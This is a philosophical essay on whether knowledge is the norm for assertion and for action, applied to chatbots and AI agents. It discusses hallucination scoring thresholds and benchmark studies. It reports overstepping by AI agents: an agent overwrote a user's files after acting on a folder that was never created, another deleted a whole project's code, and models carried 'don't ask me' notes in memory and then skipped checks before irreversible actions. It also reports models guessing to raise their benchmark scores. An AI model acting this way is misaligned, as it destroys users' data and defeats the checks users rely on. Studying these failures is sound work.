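To assert something is to claim outright that it is so, which excludes guesses and lines in a play. Williamson holds that the norm of asserting only what one knows helps to make assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is, though people can still break the norm. In his view, asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

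### Why assertion might require knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the main evidence, which comes from how people talk. If someone says that the last train has gone, we can ask "How do you know?" even though they didn't mention knowing, and they cannot properly reply that they never claimed to know. If they have no good answer, they usually retreat to "I think it has" or "It's probably gone". People also say "I don't know" when asked whether the train has gone, although the question was only about the train.

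The norm also explains an oddity that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "The train has gone, but I don't know that it has" sounds absurd, even though it could easily be true. Let p be that the train has gone, and Kp that the speaker knows this. To assert the whole sentence properly, the speaker would have to know both halves:

K(p ∧ ¬Kp) ⇒ Kp ∧ K¬Kp ⇒ Kp ∧ ¬Kp

The last step holds because knowledge is factive, and the result is a contradiction. So nobody can properly assert the sentence.

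The third piece of evidence comes from lotteries. Suppose the draw has taken place in Lottie's lottery of 10,000 tickets, but she has not heard the result. Most people think it would be wrong for her to tell a friend flatly "My ticket lost", although the chance that it did is 0.9999. They also tend to think that she does not know it lost. According to the knowledge norm, the assertion would be wrong because she does not know it.

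Critics have replies to all three. "How do you know?" may be a request for reasons, since we seldom ask whether speakers really know once they have given good ones. "The train has gone, but I'm not certain that it has" also sounds odd, which might suggest that assertion requires certainty, a standard most people find far too high. The lottery is harder to explain away, because adding tickets can make Lottie's flat statement as probable as we like without making it sound any better.

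### Weaker rules and Lackey's teacher

The simplest rival is the rule that one must assert only what is true. Matthew Weiner defends this rule by pointing to predictions, since a fan may properly say "We'll win on Saturday" without knowing it. He explains the lottery case by general principles of conversation. For example, if Lottie says her ticket lost, her friend will assume she has seen the result.

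Other philosophers hold that assertion requires justified belief. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, examines Williamson's arguments and denies that knowledge is the norm. The justified-belief view fits the case of someone who reads the time from a stopped station clock and passes it on, since they seem to have done nothing wrong. Williamson answers that they broke the rule but have a good excuse. Critics object that this answer multiplies the senses in which an assertion can be proper.

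Jennifer Lackey goes further and drops the requirement of belief. She describes Stella, a teacher whose religious faith leads her to reject evolution. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence for evolution is overwhelming, and she thinks teachers have a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Lackey thinks Stella's assertion is proper. Her rule is that one must assert that p only if it is reasonable for one to believe that p, whether or not one does.

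Stella's case is awkward for Williamson because the following claims cannot all be true:

- Stella properly asserts that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.
- She does not believe it.
- One may properly assert only what one knows.
- Whoever knows something believes it.

Lackey rejects the third claim, but someone who holds the capacity-tendency account could reject the fourth instead. Stella has the information and uses it competently in her lessons, but she generally thinks and acts like someone who rejects it. On that account, she may know that humans evolved even though she doesn't believe it, in which case she does not break the knowledge norm. Williamson's defenders could also question the first claim by saying that Stella is really telling the class what biologists have established, which she both knows and believes.

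### What the teacher implies for a speaker without beliefs

Stella's case does not show that a language model could assert things properly even if it believed nothing. Stella lacks only the belief in what she asserts. She still believes that the evidence supports evolution and that her pupils ought to hear what the evidence supports, and these beliefs explain why she says what she does.

Lackey's rule is also hard to apply to such a speaker. Believing in evolution is reasonable for Stella because she could believe it and has the evidence for it. If a model cannot believe anything, it is unclear what would make a belief reasonable for it. A rule requiring only that the speaker be in a position to know would have the same problem.

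*Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) moves the standard from the speaker to the audience. It holds that informative assertion requires you to help your audience believe what, by your lights, they are warranted in believing. This looks more promising for a chatbot, since we can often tell whether its answer gives a user good grounds for a belief. But "by your lights" still requires the speaker to have some view of the matter. A developer could drop that phrase and judge the output only by what it warrants the user in believing, but that would be a standard for useful instruments and would apply equally well to a thermometer.

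### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

A rule for assertions applies to a model's outputs only if they are assertions. Chatbots behave somewhat like people who assert things. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) points out that chatbots can defend a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported. We also object when a chatbot states a falsehood as fact but not when it puts one into a short story, which suggests that we distinguish its assertions from its fiction.

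In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current models probably cannot assert. They require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that others be able to sanction the speaker for breaking the rules. Models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Training for correctness may allow a model to meet it, but the model still fails the second.

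According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker is open to sanctions only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to this in some way. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility is not bad for them. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting mistakes and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. We would hardly say that the complaints punish the thermometer, or that it had been asserting the temperature.

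Williams and Bayne treat chatbots as borderline cases of assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, which Williams and Bayne call proto-assertion. She may not fully understand what she says, and she cares little about her reputation for accuracy, but adults still correct her and trust her more as she improves. Green and Michel reject such intermediate categories because they think one either asserts something or does not, as with promising.

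If the chatbot is not the one asserting, perhaps someone else is asserting through it. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Nickel suggests that responsibility for a machine's speech similarly lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel describe an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department. The department takes responsibility for whatever the system writes.

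This works well for the police department, but a general chatbot answers millions of questions that nobody at the company has considered. If the company were asserting every answer, the knowledge norm would require it to know every answer, and it would constantly break the norm even when the chatbot was right. The company could reasonably reply that it endorses the chatbot as a useful source, but not each sentence the chatbot produces. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises the further difficulty that we cannot make sense of our conversations with chatbots unless we attribute what they say to the chatbots themselves. We must then either broaden our notion of responsibility or deny that their outputs are real speech.

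In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) takes something like the second option. He thinks we engage in make-believe when we talk to a chatbot, as children do when they treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. He also thinks we can still learn about the world from a chatbot through what he calls quasi-testimony, as we learn from a scientific instrument. Williams and Bayne object that this understates the difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since for Mallory a chatbot is only a more convincing prop.

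Hicks, Humphries and Slater's charge of bullshit is compatible with several of these positions, because someone can assert things without caring whether they are true. Such a speaker may satisfy the truth rule by luck, but being right by luck doesn't satisfy the knowledge norm. The charge is strongest against a model trained only to predict text, and much less plausible against one that developers have trained to be correct.

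A developer can use the norm as a design standard without settling these disputes. Users often act on a chatbot's unhedged statements as they would on a person's, so a developer might want the system to state that p only when it knows that p, whether or not philosophers count the statement as an assertion.

### A scoring rule that discourages guessing

Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always make it meet this standard. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday in a fixed format "if you know", gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

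They trace such answers to both stages of training. Learning to predict text works well for facts that turn up repeatedly, such as capital cities, but there is no pattern that would let a model work out a stranger's birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model trained only on that text to get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to judge their models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that admits ignorance.

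OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and only 26 per cent wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52 per cent. The older model looks slightly better if judged by accuracy alone.

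Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If c is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is greater than 0 exactly when c > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more than t confident, assuming that its confidence matches its real chance of being right.

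| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.8 | Expected score at confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Even a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. With the same answers, o4-mini would average 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini would average 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04. Both would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time, though they answered without being told of any penalty.

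### Where a threshold and the knowledge norm part

At a threshold of 0.9, Lottie should say that her ticket lost, because her expected score is 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 9 = 0.999. The knowledge norm says that she should not. Raising the threshold does not remove the conflict, since in a fair lottery with n tickets and one winner the probability that a given ticket lost exceeds t whenever

n > 1/(1 − t)

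For a threshold of 0.999, any lottery with more than 1,000 tickets will do.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user asks whether her sister's flight landed on time, and the chatbot has no information about today's flight but knows that 96 per cent of flights on that route are on time. At a threshold of 0.9, it should answer "Yes". The user would assume that it had checked. If she asked how it knew, it would have to say that it was relying only on the route's record, and she would probably be annoyed.

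Under the knowledge norm, the chatbot can still say that flights on this route are nearly always on time, which it knows if it knows anything, and leave the user to decide whether to check. Kalai and colleagues' scoring has no category for this kind of answer, only for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They acknowledge this limitation and note that stating exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

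The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. On Baumann's view, a well-prepared but nervous pupil may know the structure of DNA while being only, say, 70 per cent convinced of it. The knowledge norm allows him to answer. At a threshold of 0.9, he should keep quiet, because his expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0. But if he says "I don't know", he says something false. He could avoid this with a neutral reply such as "I'd rather not answer", and so could a model that knows an answer but does not give it.

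The scoring rule also differs from the knowledge norm in that it rewards lucky answers. Henry, who watched last year's final by mistake, would earn a full point for saying that McEnroe is champion, because the grader checks only whether the answer is true. A threshold of 0.9 also allows some errors. A model that gives 1,000 answers, each with a 0.95 probability of being right, would on average score 500 points and make 50 false statements, each of which breaks the knowledge norm.

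However, the norm has its own weakness as an engineering standard. It only forbids asserting without knowledge, so a system that never asserts anything complies perfectly. The scoring rule gives such a system 0 points and rewards a better-informed one for answering. Developers can also check compliance with a threshold by testing whether a model's answers at t = 0.9 are mostly right, but they have no agreed test for whether it knows something.

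The two rules could be more alike if the standard for "knowing" varies with context, as philosophers such as Keith DeRose think. On this view, a user who says mistakes would have very serious consequences raises the standard for knowledge, and so for assertion, much as a higher t does. But the higher standard would have to concern more than probability, or Lottie could meet it by entering a larger lottery.

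### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Developers' own rules can be much less exact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that OpenAI specifies only a ranking, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty L greater than 0 for a wrong answer fits this ranking. Since answering has a higher expected score than not answering when confidence c > L/(1 + L), the ranking is compatible with a threshold of 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

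In the same work, they asked four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, telling them to use thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but they were still badly overconfident. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

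One simple remedy was to have the model answer each question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. On the ordinary test, which mentions no penalty and counts only correct answers, it lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would therefore have a reason not to use it.

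Smaller models may abstain often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 per cent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

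One model treated up to 40 per cent of questions inconsistently, for example by abstaining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one. A model that followed the rule could do this only if its confidence changed along with the threshold. The models did little better when Moon told them how likely a suggested answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

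Moon also had a separate program, instead of the model, decide whether to release each answer. The program used the model's own judgement of the answer to estimate how likely it was to be correct, and released it only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. It released 46 per cent of answers at a threshold of 0.5 and 4 per cent at 0.9. At 0.5 this clearly beat relying on the "I abstain" line. But the program needs questions with known answers to calibrate its estimates, and when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, it sometimes did worse than never answering.

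After training to respect thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, one of these models answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 per cent, until Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", after which it answered more than 93 per cent. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less often as the threshold rose, but the sentence about brevity still removed its caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to let a model adapt directly to any threshold a user states. An earlier method had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

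## Knowledge as the standard for what an AI agent acts on

If a chatbot wrongly says that a folder has a backup, the user can still check. If an AI agent deletes the folder on the same assumption, the files may be gone for good. Some philosophers think action is subject to a rule like the knowledge norm of assertion. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, state it for choices that depend on whether p, meaning that the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. In such a choice,

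it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting ⇔ one knows that p

The decision to delete the folder depends on whether there is a backup, so the agent may reason from "there is a backup" if and only if it knows there is one.

This principle combines two claims. The first, the knowledge norm of practical reasoning, is that we may treat p as a reason only if we know that p. The second is that anyone who knows that p may treat it as a reason.

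The evidence comes mainly from how people criticise one another. Suppose a master chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done has worked badly, even if the cake turns out perfect. Users often give AI agents conditional instructions like this, such as "delete the old folder if we have a backup".

Suppose the prize in Lottie's lottery of 10,000 tickets is $5,000, and someone offers her a cent for her ticket before the draw. She reasons that her ticket will lose, that she will get nothing if she keeps it, and that she should therefore take the cent. This is absurd, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, her reasoning is bad because she does not know that the ticket will lose.

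In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) doubts that such examples establish either claim. A host might defend giving Alison the most stew by saying that she is training for a marathon, but someone else could deserve it for a different reason, and Alison would not deserve it if another guest were starving. Similarly, we sometimes defend a choice by saying that we knew something, but we also defend choices by saying "The timetable says there's a train", or criticise someone for not being certain.

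### Acting on what one does not know

In Brown's case against necessity, a woman leaves her office at noon to catch the 12.20 express. She has checked the timetable online, but a hacker has replaced it with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Like Smith in Gettier's example, she has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. Yet her reasoning seems perfectly good, and her partner would hardly criticise it even after learning about the hacker.

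If the old timetable had been wrong, the traveller would have had a justified false belief and missed her train. Hawthorne and Stanley would say she breaks the norm in both cases but has a good excuse, because she has every reason to think she knows. Brown answers that the traveller doesn't seem to have done anything that needs excusing. Littlejohn also argues, in *Must we act only on what we know?* (2009), that we may treat something as a reason without knowing it.

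Hawthorne and Stanley describe a case in which a justified belief seems not to be enough even to excuse an action. A woman's husband goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes home, he complains that she should not have remarried without knowing that he had died. His complaint is understandable, but it is less clear that it is fair.

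Acting on probabilities seems to conflict with the knowledge standard. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that we often don't know which option will turn out best, and it is then reasonable to choose one with a good chance of success and little downside. Hawthorne and Stanley agree, but they distinguish what it is rational to do from what we may treat as our reason for doing it. A driver at a fork in the road may turn left because the restaurant is probably on the left, or because three of the five people she asked pointed that way. She can know both without knowing that the restaurant is on the left.

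The distinction can affect what people do. Someone who knows only that rain is likely may take an umbrella on a walk, while someone who knows that it will rain may stay at home. But if we can act on known probabilities, the norm forbids very few actions outright. It mostly restricts which premises we may use in deciding what to do.

### The surgeon who checks the chart

Brown's best-known case against sufficiency involves a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove his diseased left kidney that afternoon. In the operating theatre, she stops to read his notes. A student asks whether she knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, because removing the wrong one would be terrible. If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased but should not yet treat this as a reason to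 remove it.

Bets raise the same problem. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she was not.

Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that when we judge a surgeon who operates without checking, we may be judging her character rather than the particular choice. Her choice may be correct today, but the same habit could lead to disaster another day. Brown objects that if the surgeon could easily be wrong, she does not know which kidney is diseased. If she could not easily be wrong, the habit is hardly a fault, just as it is hardly a fault to cross roads that look clear, even though that habit very occasionally kills someone.

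This is a good objection when we consider one fact at a time. It is weaker when a habit covers many facts, because the surgeon might know about today's patient and be wrong about next week's. Similarly, a developer who releases an AI agent to thousands of users has to consider how it will behave across all their folders, including some that have no backup.

### Whether high stakes destroy knowledge

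Another way to defend sufficiency is to deny that the surgeon still knows which kidney is diseased. Fantl and McGrath (2014) argue in *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?* that anyone who knows that p is warranted in acting as p suggests. On their view, if the surgeon is not warranted in operating at once, she does not know, though she may have known in the morning, when nothing irreversible depended on it.

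Weatherson argues for a similar view from a low-stakes case. Anisa reads in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. She then plays a game in which she chooses one of two sentences and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. One sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the other gives the date of the battle. Anisa chooses the battle and wins, but her choice seems irrational because she took a small risk for no benefit. If she still knew the date, she would know that both choices would win. Weatherson concludes that she knew the date while reading but not while playing.

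He divides the possible views of such cases into four families, each of which has an implausible consequence. The table applies each family to the surgeon's case.

| View | Knew in the morning? | May operate without checking? | Knows in the theatre? | Cost of the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | No | No | We know far less than we think |
| Epistemicist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Taking what look like absurd risks is rational |
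| Pragmatist | Yes | No | No | A change in what is at stake can destroy knowledge |
| Orthodox | Yes | No | Yes | It can be irrational to do what one knows will turn out best |

Weatherson defends a pragmatist view but thinks most philosophers who discuss these cases hold the orthodox one, which means giving up sufficiency, the claim that knowing something is enough to make it reasonable to act on it. On his view, offering someone a bet can make them lose knowledge, and withdrawing the offer can presumably give it back.

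Hawthorne and Stanley are open to the idea that knowledge depends on the stakes, but they think Fantl and McGrath reverse the order of explanation. We ordinarily say that Lottie should not sell her lottery ticket for a cent because she does not know that it will lose, rather than that she does not know this because selling would be irrational. They also admit that appeals to high stakes cannot help with bets at very long odds, such as one that pays Liz a tiny fraction of a penny if she was born in England and costs her £3 if she was not.

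### Whether to look for the backup

Suppose an agent is 98 per cent confident that a folder has a backup. Deleting the folder gains 1 if there is a backup and loses 200 if there is not. The agent can find out for certain by checking, which costs 0.1, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The expected values are

delete at once: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 200 = −3.02

check, then delete only if there is a backup: 0.98 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.88

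If the possible loss is only 2, deleting at once has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94, which is higher than the value of checking first. Checking avoids an expected loss of 0.02 times the possible loss, so it is worth giving up 0.1 to check only if the possible loss is more than 5.

| Loss if there is no backup | Delete at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
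| 20 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 200 | −3.02 | 0.88 |

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes this kind of reasoning for deciding when an agent should ask its user a question. The agent weighs the burden of asking against how much the answer is likely to improve its final action, so it asks more readily when more is at stake.

The knowledge norm restricts what the agent may put into the calculation. An agent that takes "there is a backup" as a premise will assign a value of 1 to deleting immediately and 0.9 to checking first, so it will delete the folder however large the possible loss. The norm forbids using that premise unless the agent knows that there is a backup. An agent that doesn't know this may still delete a folder worth only 2, but it must reason from something it does know, such as how often folders of this kind have backups.

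This matters because the 98 per cent figure may be wrong. If only 80 per cent of such folders have backups, deleting at once is worth 0.4 when the loss is 2, while checking is worth 0.7. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found that even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy in a simple check-or-commit game when the prompt gave the probabilities. Models are worse at estimating the probabilities themselves. On one set of factual questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 62 percentage points, which fell to 3 after the researchers used other questions to correct the stated confidence.

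The norm does not account for the time and effort of checking or the size of the loss. An agent that lacks knowledge therefore cannot use the norm to decide whether to check, delete the folder anyway or leave it alone.

It also gives a questionable answer if the agent does know there is a backup. Hawthorne and Stanley assign a probability of 1 to whatever a person knows, even if she is slightly less than certain of it. They say that someone who knows she turned off the coffee pot, but feels anxious about it, ought not to go back and check, though they would excuse her for doing so. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows there is a backup should delete the folder at once, even when the possible loss is 200. This is hard to accept for the same reason as the claim that the surgeon should operate without checking.

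Fantl and McGrath avoid this result by letting the loss affect whether the agent knows. As Hawthorne and Stanley explain their view, someone can know that p when p's probability is below 1, as long as taking p for granted would not change which option is best. With a loss of 2, deleting at once is best either way, so the agent may know that there is a backup, but with a loss of 200 it does not know this. If the user mentions that the folder contains her wedding photos, the agent could stop knowing that there is a backup, although nothing about the backup has changed. An engineer would also have to work out whether checking is worthwhile before deciding whether the agent knows, so asking whether it knows would not help the engineer decide whether it should check.

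### The folder that was never created

In July 2025, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed his files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent began moving files as if the folder existed. Slashdot explains that each file instead took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the previous one, so only the last survived. Gemini's later explanation was that the command had "likely failed silently".

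The agent did not know that the folder existed, because there was no folder. If the command really gave no error message, Hawthorne and Stanley might excuse the mistake. But checking for the folder would have taken almost no effort, and the agent was about to risk all of the files, so even a small chance that the command had failed made checking worthwhile.

Some checks would have come too early or too late to save Gupta's files. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines commands before they run. It caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of valid ones. But a valid command to move a file can still do damage if the destination is missing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) studied checks on what an agent's actions had achieved. These reduced incorrect reports by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs,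 though they made no difference to a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously. Such a check could have saved the files if the agent had made it after trying to create the folder and before moving them.

False premises are only one cause of such losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the model was a cause in 168. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. An agent could do this while knowing who had created each file, so the knowledge norm would not prevent it.

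### Whether agents check before they act

Most benchmarks do not measure whether an agent had good grounds for what it did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that these benchmarks count an irreversible action as correct if it completes the task, even if the agent relied on information that later proves out of date. For example, an agent that deleted a folder without checking for a backup would pass if one happened to exist.

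In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, none newer than May 2026, on 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one but refuse or ask a question in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly 59.5 per cent of the time. Models were no more careful when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email, than when it only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

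Agents often failed despite having the relevant information. In 74 per cent of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the task, the agent had already seen it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests making agents look for evidence against an action before they take it, because a wrong action can pass every check meant to confirm that it is right.

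The newest models are much more careful when something alerts them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents irreversible tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Sometimes two reservations matched the description, and the researchers varied how much of this the agent's search revealed. They compared 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

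| What the search showed | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One of the two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of the two, and a note that there might be others | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of the two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search gave a count of two, the newest models always looked up the other reservation. In the last row, they had nothing to look up. The search tool's description suggested that it listed every match, so an agent that trusted it was in much the same position as someone misled by a hacked timetable. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat this result as a test of the search tool more than of the agent. Changing the tool would help, but telling the agent to act only on what it knows would not help much.

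A model that is cautious in one test may also become less cautious later. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never took irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without first asking the user or running an available check. The researchers then had the models do minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, while the user said things like "you don't need to keep asking me". The models wrote notes about this for future sessions. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66 to 81 per cent of the high-stakes episodes, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent.

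The user's remark suggests that questions are annoying, which gives the agent some reason not to ask. But it does not make a backup more likely to exist or the loss of a folder less serious. It is also no reason to skip checks that the agent can run without disturbing anyone, yet the models skipped those too.

### Whether the norm applies if an agent's beliefs are in dispute

Hawthorne and Stanley doubt that the knowledge norm for action applies to machines just because it is useful to describe them as believing things. We can predict what many kinds of artefacts will do by crediting them with partial beliefs and desires, but in their view this does not entitle us to say that an artefact has reasons for acting, or to ask what it ought to treat as a reason.

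An agent that plans might still treat something as a reason in the modest sense of using it as a premise. But if knowing requires believing and the agent believes nothing, then it knows nothing and breaks the norm whenever it uses a premise. An agent that has just opened the backup and compared the files would break the norm, and so would an agent that guessed. The norm would therefore not help a developer who wants the first kind of agent and not the second.

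The ability account makes the norm more useful because we can apply it without deciding whether the agent also believes what it knows. If the agent that opened the backup can be guided by the fact that the backup exists, it knows that the backup exists. The agent that guessed does not know this, even if it guessed right. Someone who accepts the entailment thesis can draw the same distinction by crediting the first agent with a thin belief.

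Zhao and colleagues offer a standard that mentions neither knowledge nor belief. Let σ be the set of possible situations that could have produced what the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of situations in which p is true. What the agent has observed settles that p if

σ ⊆ φ

that is, if p is true in every situation that fits the observations. If some claim behind an action remains unsettled, the agent must get an answer from the user first, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

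Like knowledge, this standard guarantees truth, because σ always includes the actual situation. It can be stricter than knowledge, because a listing of the backup's contents could in principle be faked, so we have to decide which far-fetched possibilities to ignore. It is also more lenient in one way, because an agent can have an observation that settles the matter and disregard it, as many agents did with the warning signs in Liu and colleagues' tests. To satisfy the knowledge norm on the ability account, the agent must also be able to use what it has observed. A developer can test this by changing the check's result to show an empty backup and seeing whether the agent still deletes the folder.
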